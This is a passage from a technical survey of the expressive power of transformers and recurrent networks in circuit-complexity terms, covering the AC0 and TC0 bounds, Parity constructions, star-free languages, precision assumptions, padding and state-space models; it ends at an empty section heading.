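A softmax head gives every visible position some weight, so this method doesn't apply to it. Hahn instead bounds how much any one position can matter. If every score lies between −A and A, no position can receive a weight above e^(2A)/n. Swapping one symbol may greatly change the vector at its own position, but it changes the vectors elsewhere only in proportion to 1/n. Later layers enlarge these changes by at most a constant factor, provided the feedforward functions are Lipschitz, meaning that the change in output is at most a constant multiple of the change in input.

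Changing one bit of a string flips its parity, but on long inputs it leaves the network's final vector almost unchanged. The network's confidence must therefore fall towards 50% as inputs get longer. This does not rule out perfect accuracy, since a network that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.5001 is always right. Hahn explains that a bound on accuracy would be hard to prove, because showing that softmax transformers cannot evaluate Boolean formulas perfectly would separate a version of TC0 from NC1.

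Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a softmax transformer with exactly this shrinking margin that computes Parity at every length using two layers and two heads. An extra token at position 0 collects the answer, and the position encoding gives position i the numbers i/n and cos(iπ), where cos(iπ) is 1 for even i and −1 for odd i. Let k be the number of ones.

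1. In the first layer, a head with equal weights averages the bits and obtains k/n. It obtains 1/n in the same way, by averaging a marker on the extra token.
2. The feedforward step at each position i computes [max(0, k−i−1) − 2·max(0, k−i) + max(0, k−i+1)]/n. This is 1/n at position k and zero everywhere else.
3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even ones. The difference between their averages is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

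For even n, the size of that difference is 2·tanh(c)/n², where c is a constant that sets how strongly the heads weight their positions. With c = 1, it is about 0.015 at ten tokens and 0.0000015 at a thousand. At a thousand tokens, the network gives the right answer a probability of roughly 0.5000004. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 bits, and it made no mistakes.

So the two results are compatible. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) restates Hahn's assumptions as Lipschitz activations and a fixed margin between acceptance and rejection, and Chiang and Cholak's network has no fixed margin. They also show that layer normalisation can restore the margin, because dividing a vector by its standard deviation turns a tiny difference into a large one. This works only if ε, the small constant added to the variance, is exactly zero, and every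 implementation they knew of uses a nonzero ε.

Another remedy is to multiply all attention scores by log n, so that they are no longer bounded. Chiang and Cholak tested this on the task of reporting a string's first bit. Standard transformers trained on strings of ten bits did hardly better than chance on strings of a thousand, while those with scaled scores got them all right. Scaling did not make Parity learnable. The error oscillates rapidly as one weight varies near their hand-built solution, which would make that solution hard to find by gradient descent.

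The encoding i/n drew objections because n is not available at most positions under a causal mask. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) avoids this encoding with three layers, but needs attention without a mask. The latest construction is in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* by Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026). It has four layers and works with or without a mask, using softmax, no layer normalisation and encodings that don't depend on n. Its attention scores peak sharply at the position whose number equals a count of ones, and the head then retrieves whether that position is even or odd. Because the scores grow with n, the output keeps a constant margin. The construction requires large numbers, since one coordinate of the encoding is i¹⁰, which reaches 10³⁰ at the thousandth token.

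Kozachinskiy and colleagues also prove that a transformer with one softmax layer cannot compute Parity. In such a transformer, each head's output at the last position is a ratio of two linear functions of the bits, so a fixed number of polynomial inequalities of fixed degree determine the answer. Such functions have average sensitivity at most √n times a power of log n, far below Parity's n.

### From transformer to circuit

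Hahn's theorem shows that hard attention is weak but doesn't place hard-attention transformers in a circuit class. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) does this by converting the whole transformer into a circuit. The scoring and feedforward functions can be arbitrary and use real numbers of unlimited precision. The only requirement is that each head read the position with the highest score, choosing the leftmost if there is a tie.

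In a small example of the construction, a transformer with one layer and one head must decide whether the first 1 in a string is at an even position. The input is 011 followed by an end marker $, so n = 4. From the last position, the head gives every 1 a score of 1 and every other symbol a score of 0. The transformer accepts if the head attends to a 1 at an even position.

The proof first replaces every vector with a record of what went into it. The initial record at each position holds its symbol, its number and the input length, so the input 011$ gives (0, 1, 4), (1, 2, 4), (1, 3, 4) and ($, 4, 4). After each layer, a position keeps its old record and appends the records of the positions its heads attend to. In this example, the last position attends to position 2, so its new record contains ($, 4, 4) and (1, 2, 4). Anyone who knows the transformer can recompute the original vectors from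 these records. The proof also replaces each attention score with a whole number, its rank in a sorted list of all the scores that could occur. Ranks are enough because hard attention depends only on the order of the scores.

These records are short. If a symbol takes s bits, an initial record takes 2·⌈log₂(n+1)⌉ + s bits, and each layer multiplies the length by at most H + 1. After k layers a record has at most

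(H + 1)^k · (2·⌈log₂(n+1)⌉ + s)

bits. In the example that is 8 bits before the layer and 16 after it. For any fixed k and H the length is O(log n), so unlimited precision gains the transformer nothing. Its vectors can hold endless digits, but those digits can only encode which few positions the heads have read.

By the lookup lemma, a polynomial-size table can now compute any function of one or two records. For each head and each pair of positions, one table computes the score, and all these tables operate in parallel. The feedforward functions need no separate gates, because the tables that later use a record can include their effect.

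To find the highest score for a given attending position, the circuit compares all pairs of positions j and j′. For each pair, a lookup table outputs 1 if j scores at least as high as j′. An AND over all j′ marks each j that has the highest score, and another AND keeps a marked position only if no earlier position is marked.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 0 | 1 | 1 | $ |
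| Score from position 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Highest score | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leftmost with the highest score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit then copies the chosen record. It takes the AND of each bit of each record with the final mark for that record's position, then takes the OR of the results across positions. In binary the four position numbers are 001, 010, 011 and 100, so their middle bits are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Only position 2 is marked, so the AND gives 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the OR gives 1, which is the middle bit of 010. The copied record has a 1 at position 2, so the last table accepts.

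If NOT gates count as a layer, the scores take depth 3, the comparisons 3, the first marks 1, the leftmost mark 2 and the copying 2. Each transformer layer therefore takes depth 11, and the final table adds 3, so a transformer with K layers becomes a circuit of depth 11K + 3 at every input length. Each head in each layer needs n² scoring tables and about n³ comparison tables, all of polynomial size, so the circuit family is in AC0.

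The bound on the circuit's size is polynomial in n, but nobody could build a circuit that large. With 12 layers of 12 heads, a final record can list 13¹² entries, or about 23 trillion, and the bound is n raised to a power in the tens of trillions.

### What the AC0 bound leaves open

The circuit family is nonuniform because Hao and colleagues allow any function as the position encoding, including an uncomputable one that marks which programs halt. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) point out in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that uniform bounds are possible for some position encodings. The impossibility results still hold, because the lower bound for Parity also covers nonuniform families.

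AC0 circuits can simulate transformers with unique hard attention, but these transformers cannot solve every problem in AC0. *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2023) shows this with approximate majority. AC0 circuits exist that accept every string with at least two thirds ones and reject every string with at most one third, and that may answer either way in between. Suppose a transformer with unique hard attention gave the same answers as these circuits. By Hahn's theorem, one could fix a tenth of the bits so that the output depended on at most a constant number c of the others, and then fix those c as well. Setting all the remaining bits to 0 gives a string that the circuits reject, and setting them all to 1 gives one that they accept, but the transformer's output is the same for both.

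Hahn's older theorem thus rules out a problem that the AC0 bound cannot. If a task is in AC0, this bound does not rule it out, but there may still be no transformer that solves it. Altabaa and colleagues make the same criticism of circuit-complexity upper bounds in general.

### Masked attention and the star-free languages

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) considers transformers with unique hard attention, no position encoding, and a strict mask, under which each position can read only the positions before it. These transformers recognise all the star-free languages and no others.

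One half of the proof uses the fact that, without position numbers, the records do not grow with n. With three symbols and one head, there are three possible vectors at the start. After one layer there are at most 3·4 = 12, since each position combines its own vector with one of the three or, at the first position, with nothing. After two layers there are at most 12·13 = 156. A fixed number of bits is therefore enough to record a vector at any input length. Yang and colleagues translate the whole computation into linear temporal logic, whose formulas are true or false at each position of a string. This logic defines exactly the star-free languages.

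The other half translates formulas into attention. The logic's main operator is "since". The formula "φ since ψ" holds at a position if ψ held at some earlier position and φ has held everywhere in between. To test it, a head attends to the nearest earlier position where ψ holds or φ fails, and checks whether ψ holds there. If ψ holds there, φ must have held at every position in between, so the formula is true. If ψ doesn't hold there, then φ fails there, so no earlier position can make the formula true.

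Matching brackets with bounded nesting shows how layers combine such steps. For brackets nested at most two deep, the first layer finds the pairs that close immediately. The second skips those pairs and checks that the remaining brackets alternate between opening and closing. Adding a layer always lets these transformers compute more. For example, over the letters a, b and c, k layers can find k a's in a row, ignoring any c's among them, but not k + 1.

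The result depends on a mask that stops each position from attending to itself. Standard transformers allow this, and with that change alone, a transformer without position encodings cannot distinguish a letter from the same letter repeated. It therefore cannot recognize the star-free language of strings ab, abab, ababab and so on.

### What position information adds

The example of the first 1 at an even position is not star-free, because it requires counting zeros modulo 2. It needs a position encoding that separates even positions from odd ones. If the encoding consists of sines and cosines with rational frequencies, Yang and colleagues prove that masked hard attention recognises exactly the regular languages in AC0. (The frequencies in the original transformer were not rational, so even this exact result fits real models only loosely.)

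Barceló and colleagues remove the mask and allow any position encoding, including one that depends on the input length n. Transformers with unique hard attention can then recognise every language definable by a first-order sentence that may use arbitrary properties of single positions, such as "x is the middle position" or "x is a prime number". These languages include all regular languages in AC0 and some non-regular ones, such as the strings of a's followed by equally many b's.

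Without a mask, the difficulty is making a head attend to the nearest suitable position ahead. Barceló and colleagues place position i on a circle at the angle (π/10)·(1 − 2^(−i)). The points get closer together as i grows, so from any position, every later one is closer than every earlier one, and the next position is the closest of all. But the gaps halve at each step, so around the thousandth token, the scores a head must compare differ only near the 2,000th binary digit. Hao and colleagues' proof allows such precision, but no practical number format provides it.

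Barceló and colleagues left open whether unmasked transformers can recognize languages that this logic cannot define. Yang and colleagues show that masked transformers whose position encoding takes only finitely many values recognize exactly the languages that the logic defines.

### Averaging over ties

All of these limits depend on each head reading a single position, so they don't apply to average hard attention. A head that gives every position the same score returns the fraction of ones, and the feedforward step then only has to check whether that fraction exceeds one half. One layer with one head can therefore compute Majority, which is outside AC0. Barceló and colleagues show that average hard attention also recognises Parity, along with every other language of bit strings in which membership depends only on the length and the number of ones.

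Hao and colleagues' construction fails at its first step for average hard attention. A record would have to specify which set of positions the head averaged over, and O(log n) bits can't distinguish all 2ⁿ subsets of n positions. Adding majority gates makes the simulation work and places average hard attention in TC0.

Average hard attention also needs precision that grows with input length to compute functions outside AC0. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that the ranking reverses at fixed precision, where average hard attention and softmax attention are equally powerful and both are strictly weaker than unique hard attention. Averaging over n positions gives each a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero once n is large enough, whereas a head that reads a single position always gives it a weight of 1.

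## Simulation proofs for softmax attention: how precision decides between AC0 and TC0

A softmax transformer stays inside AC0 if it stores every number in a fixed number of bits and rounds after every addition. If the number of bits grows with log n, the transformer can count, and simulating it requires the majority gates of TC0. The difference is due to a single operation, adding n numbers.

### The sum inside softmax

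At each position i, softmax attention computes

(Σ_j exp(s_ij)·v_j) / (Σ_j exp(s_ij)),

which is one sum over all visible positions divided by another. At fixed width, every other step in a layer combines only a few numbers. If these have O(log n) bits, the lookup lemma gives a small AC0 circuit for each step. The lemma doesn't help with the two sums, because they depend on all n positions.

AC0 circuits cannot add n numbers exactly, even when each number is a single bit. The sum is then the number of ones. Its last binary digit is the parity of the bits, and comparing the sum with n/2 decides Majority. AC0 circuits can compute neither parity nor Majority, so they cannot compute the sum.

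TC0 circuits can add n whole numbers of at most c·log₂ n bits each, for a constant c, by counting. The circuit connects a bit worth 4 to a threshold gate with four wires, a bit worth 2 with two wires, and so on, so the number of wires carrying a 1 equals the sum. For 5 + 3 + 6 (101, 011 and 110 in binary), 14 of the gate's 21 wires carry a 1. Each bit is worth at most n^c, so the number of wires stays polynomial in n. The circuit finds the exact total by using one such gate for each possible threshold.

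### Rounding after every addition

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that constant precision keeps a transformer in AC0. In the paper's model, every operation rounds its result to the nearest representable number, and a result that is too large becomes the largest representable number. Attention adds its terms from left to right and rounds after each addition.

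The denominator of softmax is the easy case because its terms are never negative, so the running total never falls. If the format has 256 values, the total can rise at most 255 times, however many terms there are. A circuit can therefore have one branch for each possible choice of where the total rises and to what values. Each branch checks that the chosen terms cause those rises and that all the other terms are too small to change the total. The number of choices of positions is at most about n^255, which is polynomial in n but makes the circuit too large to build.

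The numerator may include negative terms, so its running total can rise and fall any number of times. Li and colleagues treat the addition as a finite automaton whose state is the running total. Their proof relies on rounded addition preserving order. If one total is at least as large as another, it stays at least as large after adding the same term to both and rounding.

For example, suppose the totals are whole numbers from −3 to 3, and the terms +2 and −1 alternate. Starting from 0, the total after each pair of terms is 1, 2, 2, 2 and so on. Starting from −3, it is −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 2. Repeating any other block of terms also makes the total settle. Addition preserves order, so a block that raises the total once cannot lower it the next time. Since there are only finitely many values, the total rises until it settles. Similarly, if the block lowers the total at first, the total falls until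 it settles.

So repeatedly adding the same block of terms cannot make the total cycle through different values. An automaton with this property is counter-free, and counter-free automata recognise exactly the star-free languages, all of which are in AC0. An automaton for Parity is not counter-free because each 1 swaps its two states, which reverses their order.

The circuit comes from a 1960s theorem of Krohn and Rhodes, which splits any counter-free automaton into a chain of simpler ones. In each simpler automaton, a symbol either leaves the state alone or resets it to a fixed value. A circuit can compute that state as in carry lookahead, by finding the last symbol that reset it. The chain's length depends on how many values the number format has, but not on n, so the circuit has constant depth.

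The result holds even if the width grows polynomially with n, because the dot products inside the transformer are sums of the same kind. It also holds with about log n steps of chain of thought. But it requires totals to stop at the largest representable number. If they wrapped around instead, as integer arithmetic does on most computers, adding ones would count them modulo a power of two, and the last bit of the total would be their parity.

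### Rounding once, after the sum

Constant precision alone does not put a transformer in AC0. In *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, the transformer also stores every number in a fixed number of bits, but it computes each average exactly and rounds only the result. This rounding lets it compute Majority with a single binary digit after the point. Suppose a head gives equal weight to all n positions, and the value is ½ at each 1 and 0 at each 0. With 501 ones among 1,001 bits, the exact average is about 0.2502, which rounds to ½. With 500 ones, it is about 0.2498, which rounds to 0.

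The paper places all such transformers in a logic that can count positions and compare the counts using linear equations and inequalities. Each count covers the positions that hold a given symbol and have a given remainder modulo some fixed number. This logic cannot express parity. If we change zeros to ones one at a time, at positions with the same remainder, each comparison can switch between true and false at most twice, but the parity changes at every step.

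The logic is strictly weaker than uniform TC0, because it cannot define the language of strings made of zeros followed by equally many ones. The position encodings consist of sines and cosines with rational frequencies, so they repeat every M positions for some M. If M is 4, the first and fifth positions have the same encoding, so the transformer cannot distinguish 00001111 from 10000111, which differ only by a swap of the symbols at those positions. An AC0 circuit can recognise the language, so these transformers fail on a problem inside AC0 even though they can solve one outside it.

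### Precision that grows with the input

Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, prove a TC0 bound for average hard attention. Their transformers store numbers as floats, which the paper defines as fractions whose denominator is a power of two. The scoring and feedforward functions can be any functions whose output is at most a constant factor longer than their input. Each vector then needs only O(log n) bits, and TC0 circuits can simulate the transformer. AC0 circuits are not enough, because such a transformer can recognise Majority.

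If the numbers may be arbitrary fractions, the same kind of transformer can recognise every language. Suppose position i adds 1 divided by the i-th prime to a sum if its bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each contribution takes only O(log n) bits to write down, but the sum determines the whole input. For example, 7/10 can only be 1/2 + 1/5, so the ones are at positions 1 and 3. An arbitrary feedforward function can then map each sum to the right answer.

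Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, extend the TC0 bound to softmax, and in fact to any attention function, as long as every number has O(log n) bits. Their circuit handles each layer in five stages:

1. Lookup tables compute exp(s_ij) for every pair of positions.
2. An adder made of threshold gates sums these to give the denominators.
3. Lookup tables compute each weight times its value.
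4. A second adder sums the results.
5. Lookup tables compute the feedforward step.

A lookup table has depth 3. If the adder has depth a, a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)·d. Like computer arithmetic, the adder is approximate, because it discards terms that are negligible compared with the large ones.

The circuit family is also uniform, since an algorithm with logarithmic memory can generate it. Strobl (2023) also obtains uniform circuits for average-hard attention in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits*. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) proves uniformity for softmax attention under the stricter logarithmic-time condition.

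Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, keeps that strict condition and removes most of the limits on precision. There are three results:

- Average hard attention is in TC0 with no rounding at all, if the weights are fractions and there is no layer normalisation.
- Softmax attention is in TC0 if its numbers have polynomially many bits.
- Softmax attention on exact real numbers is in TC0 if the output always stays at least 2^(−n^c) away from zero, for some constant c.

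The result for average hard attention is compatible with the one about arbitrary fractions because the two papers allow different feedforward steps. Merrill and colleagues allow almost any function, which can act as an unlimited lookup table on the total, while Chiang uses ordinary ReLU networks. Chiang's proof bounds the length of the fractions. Putting n fractions over a common denominator makes them up to about n times longer, so after L layers they have on the order of n^L times as many bits as the position encodings. That length is still polynomial, and TC0 circuits can add, multiply and divide numbers of polynomial length. The hard part, multiplying n numbers together, follows from a theorem that Hesse and colleagues published in 2002.

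Softmax with polynomially many bits needs a different way of adding. A floating-point number consists of some digits and an exponent that places the point. If the exponent has polynomially many bits, two numbers can differ so much in size that writing both out in full would take exponentially many digits. Chiang's circuit groups terms of similar size into blocks, with wide gaps between blocks, and adds up each block exactly. The largest block sum determines the answer, unless it lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers. In that case, the sign of the next largest block sum determines which way to round.

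The bound for exact real numbers applies to the network that Chiang and Cholak built by hand for Parity, because the network's output shrinks only as 1/n², far more slowly than 2^(−n^c). A softmax transformer could compute something outside TC0 only if its outputs approached zero faster than 2^(−n^c) for every constant c.

All these proofs add the terms exactly or almost exactly, then round. Li and colleagues prove a TC0 bound for rounding after each addition at logarithmic precision, but only for fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent, and they leave the floating-point case open. Their AC0 proof doesn't carry over to that case because its circuit gets deeper as the number of representable values grows.

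The TC0 bounds do not rule out Parity, Majority or bracket matching, but they rule out every NC1-complete problem if TC0 and NC1 differ. Chiang gives the example of Boolean formulas such as (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1). Some transformers can check that the brackets match, but deciding whether the formula is true is NC1-complete.

### Exact results for padded transformers

Like the AC0 bound for hard attention, most of these theorems are only upper bounds. Transformers may fall short of them partly because they do too little computation. Attention on n tokens compares about n² pairs, whereas an AC0 or TC0 circuit may have n³ or even n^10 gates. Padding the input with blank tokens allows more computation, and the transformer processes these tokens in parallel with the rest.

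*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that adding polynomially many blank tokens makes the bounds exact. With this padding, transformers whose width grows as log n compute exactly the functions in AC0 at constant precision and exactly those in TC0 at logarithmic precision, with or without a causal mask.

The simulation uses one blank token for each gate and one for each wire of a given circuit, and the position encodings contain the circuit's layout. Two transformer layers simulate each circuit layer. In the first, each wire token copies the value of the gate that the wire comes from. In the second, each gate token attends to its wires, and the feedforward step turns the result into 0 or 1.

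Clamped arithmetic lets attention compute an OR gate with a thousand inputs at constant precision. With four binary digits on each side of the point, the largest number is 15.9375. If all thousand inputs have score 0, the softmax denominator should be 1,000 but stops at 15.9375, so each weight rounds to 1/16. A single 1 among the inputs therefore gives a result of 1/16, which the feedforward step can detect. Without clamping, the result would be the true average, 0.001, which rounds to 0 at this precision.

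Without blank tokens, a constant-precision transformer cannot compute every function in AC0, at least if the weights may differ for every input length. A circuit of some fixed polynomial size can simulate the transformer, and AC0 contains functions that need larger circuits. For uniform families, London and Kanade prove a weaker separation, which applies at a fixed depth and needs more than polynomially many blank tokens. Li and colleagues obtain the same two equalities without blank tokens by letting the width grow polynomially, which gives each position enough space of its own.

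*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* shows which of these assumptions matter. Its central quantity is the volume of a transformer, which is the width multiplied by the precision:

V(n) = D(n)·b(n).

This is the number of bits available at each position in each layer. The volume must be at least proportional to log n for every position to have its own label. Once the volume is sufficient, only the precision affects which class a padded transformer of constant depth computes:

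| Precision | Width | Volume sufficient? | What padded transformers compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | constant | no | some part of AC0, not yet characterised |
| constant | log n up to polynomial | yes | exactly AC0 |
| log n up to polynomial | constant up to polynomial | yes | exactly TC0 |

The table applies to both softmax and average hard attention, and to families that an algorithm with logarithmic memory can generate. Extra width cannot replace precision: even with polynomially many coordinates, constant-precision transformers remain in AC0. In the other direction, logarithmic precision makes up for constant width. The proof labels position t with just two numbers,

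(√(1/t), √(1 − 1/t)),

which form a vector of length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is largest when they are equal, so attention can pick out a single position. Around position 1,000, neighbouring labels have a dot product only about 10^(−10) below the maximum, so the scores need some 33 binary digits.

These equalities depend on padding. The paper conjectures that unpadded transformers whose volume grows only as log n cannot compute all of AC0 or TC0, unless small circuits turn out to be as powerful as large ones.

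### Constant width without padding

With constant width, constant precision and no padding, a softmax transformer is much weaker than AC0. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) shows that, with a strict causal mask and no position encoding, it recognises exactly the languages definable in temporal logic whose only temporal operator is "past". The formula "past ψ" holds at a position if ψ held at some earlier one. Masked transformers with unique hard attention can also express "since", which lets them recognise all the star-free languages.

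An equivalent description uses automata that never return to a state after leaving it. Such an automaton can check whether a string starts with a, or whether it contains an a, later a b, and later still a c. It cannot check whether the last symbol is an a, since it would have to switch back and forth between states as it reads the string. It also cannot check whether brackets match, even when the nesting depth is bounded.

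Even the operator "past" takes some care to build. Because small weights round to zero in Li and Cotterell's model, softmax can cover only a bounded number of positions. A head that looks for earlier positions where ψ holds therefore fails when there are too many of them. A second head repairs this. It looks only for positions where ψ holds and the first head succeeded, and there are never too many of those. The table shows the steps when attention can cover just one position at a time:

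| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ holds | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First head finds an earlier ψ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ψ holds and the first head succeeded | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second head finds an earlier such position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either head succeeded | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is correct, since ψ holds at position 1 and so "past ψ" holds everywhere after it.

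Whether equal attention weights vanish depends on how the arithmetic is modelled. In London and Kanade's clamped arithmetic, they never fall to zero, so the part of Li and Cotterell's proof that limits attention to a bounded number of positions does not apply without changes.

Li and Cotterell also trained transformers of this kind, using 32-bit numbers, on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. At least one training run reached 100 percent accuracy on each of the five languages inside the predicted class, but no run did on any language outside it. The best runs reached 64.8 percent on a language called LAST, 83.4 percent on brackets of two nested levels and 52.1 percent on Parity. An LSTM, a common type of RNN, reached 100 percent on every language.

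The results match the theory closely, but rounding cannot be the reason. As Li and Cotterell point out, 32-bit attention could cover all 500 positions without any weights rounding to zero. Some of the failures may be due to the missing position encodings, and others to the difficulty of training.

### Real number formats and a million tokens

Real models use fixed-size number formats, but their inputs are also limited in length, so the formats may be large enough for every length in use.

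London and Kanade argue for constant precision. Many deployed models use low-bit arithmetic, which commonly rounds to the nearest value and clips values that are too large, much as their definitions do. Merrill and Sabharwal concede that fixed precision is more restrictive than their assumption.

They defend logarithmic precision on other grounds. It gives each vector enough bits to point to any position but too few to store the whole input, as in real models. GPT-3 read up to 2,048 tokens when they wrote, and pointing to one of these takes 11 bits, fewer than the 16 or 32 in a single number. A million tokens need 20 bits, too many for a single 16-bit number, but a model can spread them over several coordinates.

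Counting is more demanding, because the total has to fit into one number while attention adds it up. If a computer adds ones to a floating-point total, the total eventually becomes so large that adding another 1 no longer changes it:

| Format | Significant binary digits | Total at which adding 1 has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit float with 4 exponent bits | 4 | 16 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 256 |
| Standard 16-bit float | 11 | 2,048 |
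| Standard 32-bit float | 24 | 16,777,216 |

A head can compute Majority by adding 1 for each one and subtracting 1 for each zero. On a million tokens, with 500,001 ones followed by 499,999 zeros, a bfloat16 total climbs to 256 and stays there, then falls to −256 during the zeros and stays there. The answer is wrong and depends only on the end of the string. Li and colleagues' proof describes this behaviour, which already appears at lengths thousands of times shorter than a million tokens. With a 32-bit total, the sum is exactly 2. Dividing by a million gives 0.000002, which even a 16-bit float can store, so the answer is right.

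The format of the running total therefore matters more than the format of the stored numbers. AI chips commonly multiply 8- or 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits. Quantising the weights matters even less, since the TC0 constructions in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* need growing precision only for the values computed from the input. Chips also add many terms in parallel and combine the partial sums in a tree, but Li and colleagues prove their AC0 bound only for left-to-right addition and leave trees to future work.

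Experiments on short inputs cannot decide between the two conventions. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on Majority with 8 to 32 bits, and the best still scored above 90 percent at 256 bits, on a scale where guessing scores zero. They treat this as evidence against theories that place transformers in AC0. But at 256 bits, even a total kept in bfloat16 would be correct, so a transformer with constant precision could pass the same test.

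*Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* analyzes a transformer that stores numbers at fixed precision but averages them exactly. At a million tokens, this is the closest match to a model that stores 16-bit numbers and adds in 32 bits. The AC0 bound becomes relevant to counting only beyond about 17 million tokens, or on hardware that keeps its totals in 8 or 16 bits.

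## Simulation proofs for recurrent networks: which ones fit in constant depth

Unrolling an RNN token by token gives a circuit whose depth grows with the number of tokens, n. Suppose the state takes seven bits, enough to follow the S5 word problem, and each token takes seven more. By the lookup lemma, each bit of the new state is an OR of at most 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ANDs, so one update has depth 3 if NOT gates count as a layer. Unrolling a thousand tokens therefore gives depth 3,000. The circuit's size grows only in proportion to n, which AC0 allows. To fit in constant depth, a circuit has to compute the final state without computing all the earlier ones in turn.

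An RNN with fixed size and constant precision is a finite automaton, and each token defines a function from states to states. A circuit can compose these functions in pairs, just as a computer multiplies the matrices of a linear RNN, and reach the final state after n tokens in about log₂ n rounds. Every such RNN is therefore in NC1. For a seven-bit state, each function is a table of only 128 entries. But a state of a thousand 16-bit numbers has 2^16,000 possible values, so the tables are too large to build for networks of realistic size.

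Whether constant depth is enough depends on which functions the tokens can apply to the state. A one-bit state allows only four: keep the bit, set it to 1, set it to 0, or flip it.

| What tokens can do to the bit | Constant-depth circuit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| keep, set, reset | yes | only the last write matters |
| flip, set, reset | yes | after the last write, every token flips the bit |
| keep, flip | no | the bit can compute Parity |

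In the second row, a write at position j is followed by n − j flips. Each circuit has a fixed input length n, so its wiring can depend on whether n − j is odd. The table is consistent with the criterion of Barrington and colleagues for regular languages.

### Finding the last write

Let s_j be 1 if token j sets the bit and r_j be 1 if token j resets it. If the bit starts at 0, its final value is

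h_n = OR over all j ≤ n of (s_j ∧ ¬r_{j+1} ∧ … ∧ ¬r_n).

The bit ends at 1 exactly when some token sets it and no later token resets it. One AND for each position j checks whether this holds for token j, and an OR combines the results. For the tokens set, keep, reset, set, keep, the AND for j = 1 outputs 0 because of the reset at position 3, but the AND for j = 4 outputs 1, so the bit ends at 1. This is the carry-lookahead formula again, with "set" in place of "generate a carry". It has depth 2, and for 1,000 tokens it needs 1,000 ANDs and one OR.

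Cells of this kind become more useful when later cells can read earlier ones. Two of them can check that a string has no two ones in a row. The first cell holds the most recent bit, because a 1 sets it and a 0 resets it. A token sets the second cell if it is a 1 and the first cell already held a 1, and nothing resets the second cell. For the input 0110:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
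| Bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First cell before this bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second cell after this bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second cell ends at 1, so the string breaks the rule. A circuit computes the first cell's value at all positions in parallel, with one copy of the formula for each position. Small lookup tables then determine which tokens set the second cell, and the formula gives that cell's final value. Each further cell adds a fixed number of layers, whatever the length of the input. Chains of such cells can recognise every star-free language, by the Krohn-Rhodes theorem.

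### Linear RNNs with non-negative gates

Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, build these chains from the layers of a state-space model. In the models they study, each coordinate of the state has its own update,

h_t = a(x_t)·h_{t−1} + b(x_t),

and the multiplier a is the gate. Setting the coordinate takes a = 0 and b = 1, resetting takes a = 0 and b = 0, and keeping takes a = 1 and b = 0.

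When two cells are connected, the second needs the first cell's state from before the current token, but a layer passes on the state from after it. Sarrof and colleagues therefore insert a layer that stores the previous symbol by shifting old symbols into lower digits. A gate of 1/2 would shift them by one binary digit per step, but then a history encoded as 0.0111…1 could come arbitrarily close to 0.1, and rounding would hide the difference. With a gate of 1/4, the two cases stay a fixed distance apart.

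If the gates are never negative, these models recognise all the star-free languages and no other regular languages. For any regular language that isn't star-free, there are strings u, v and w such that uvⁿw is in the language for infinitely many n and outside it for infinitely many n. Each copy of v updates a coordinate in the first layer by the same rule h → αh + β, with α ≥ 0. The coordinate therefore either converges or grows without limit in one direction, and normalisation turns unlimited growth into a fixed value. At finite precision, the first layer's output eventually stops changing from one copy of v to the next, so the second layer also receives a repeating input, and the same argument applies to each later layer. The model therefore gives the same answer for all large n, which is wrong for infinitely many of them. The result covers Mamba, whose gates are exponentials and therefore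 positive.

"Finite precision" here limits the number of digits after the point but not the size of the number. With a gate of 1 and increments of +1 and −1, a coordinate can count without limit. Sarrof and colleagues use such counters to match brackets of one kind at any depth, and the same counter decides Majority. Both languages are non-regular and outside AC0. The counter doesn't help with Parity, because the output network can easily determine the sign of a large number but not whether it is odd.

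*On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) keeps the state finite by fixing the total number of bits and capping any result that is too large. Diagonal models with non-negative gates can still recognise every star-free language. They cannot determine whether a string of a's has even length, although that task is in AC0.

The argument that Li and colleagues use for rounded sums in attention also gives an upper bound for diagonal models with non-negative gates at constant precision. Multiplying by a non-negative gate preserves order, as do adding, rounding and capping, so each coordinate is a counter-free automaton. Chains of counter-free automata are also counter-free. These models therefore recognise exactly the star-free languages, and AC0 circuits can simulate them.

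### Nonlinear cascades

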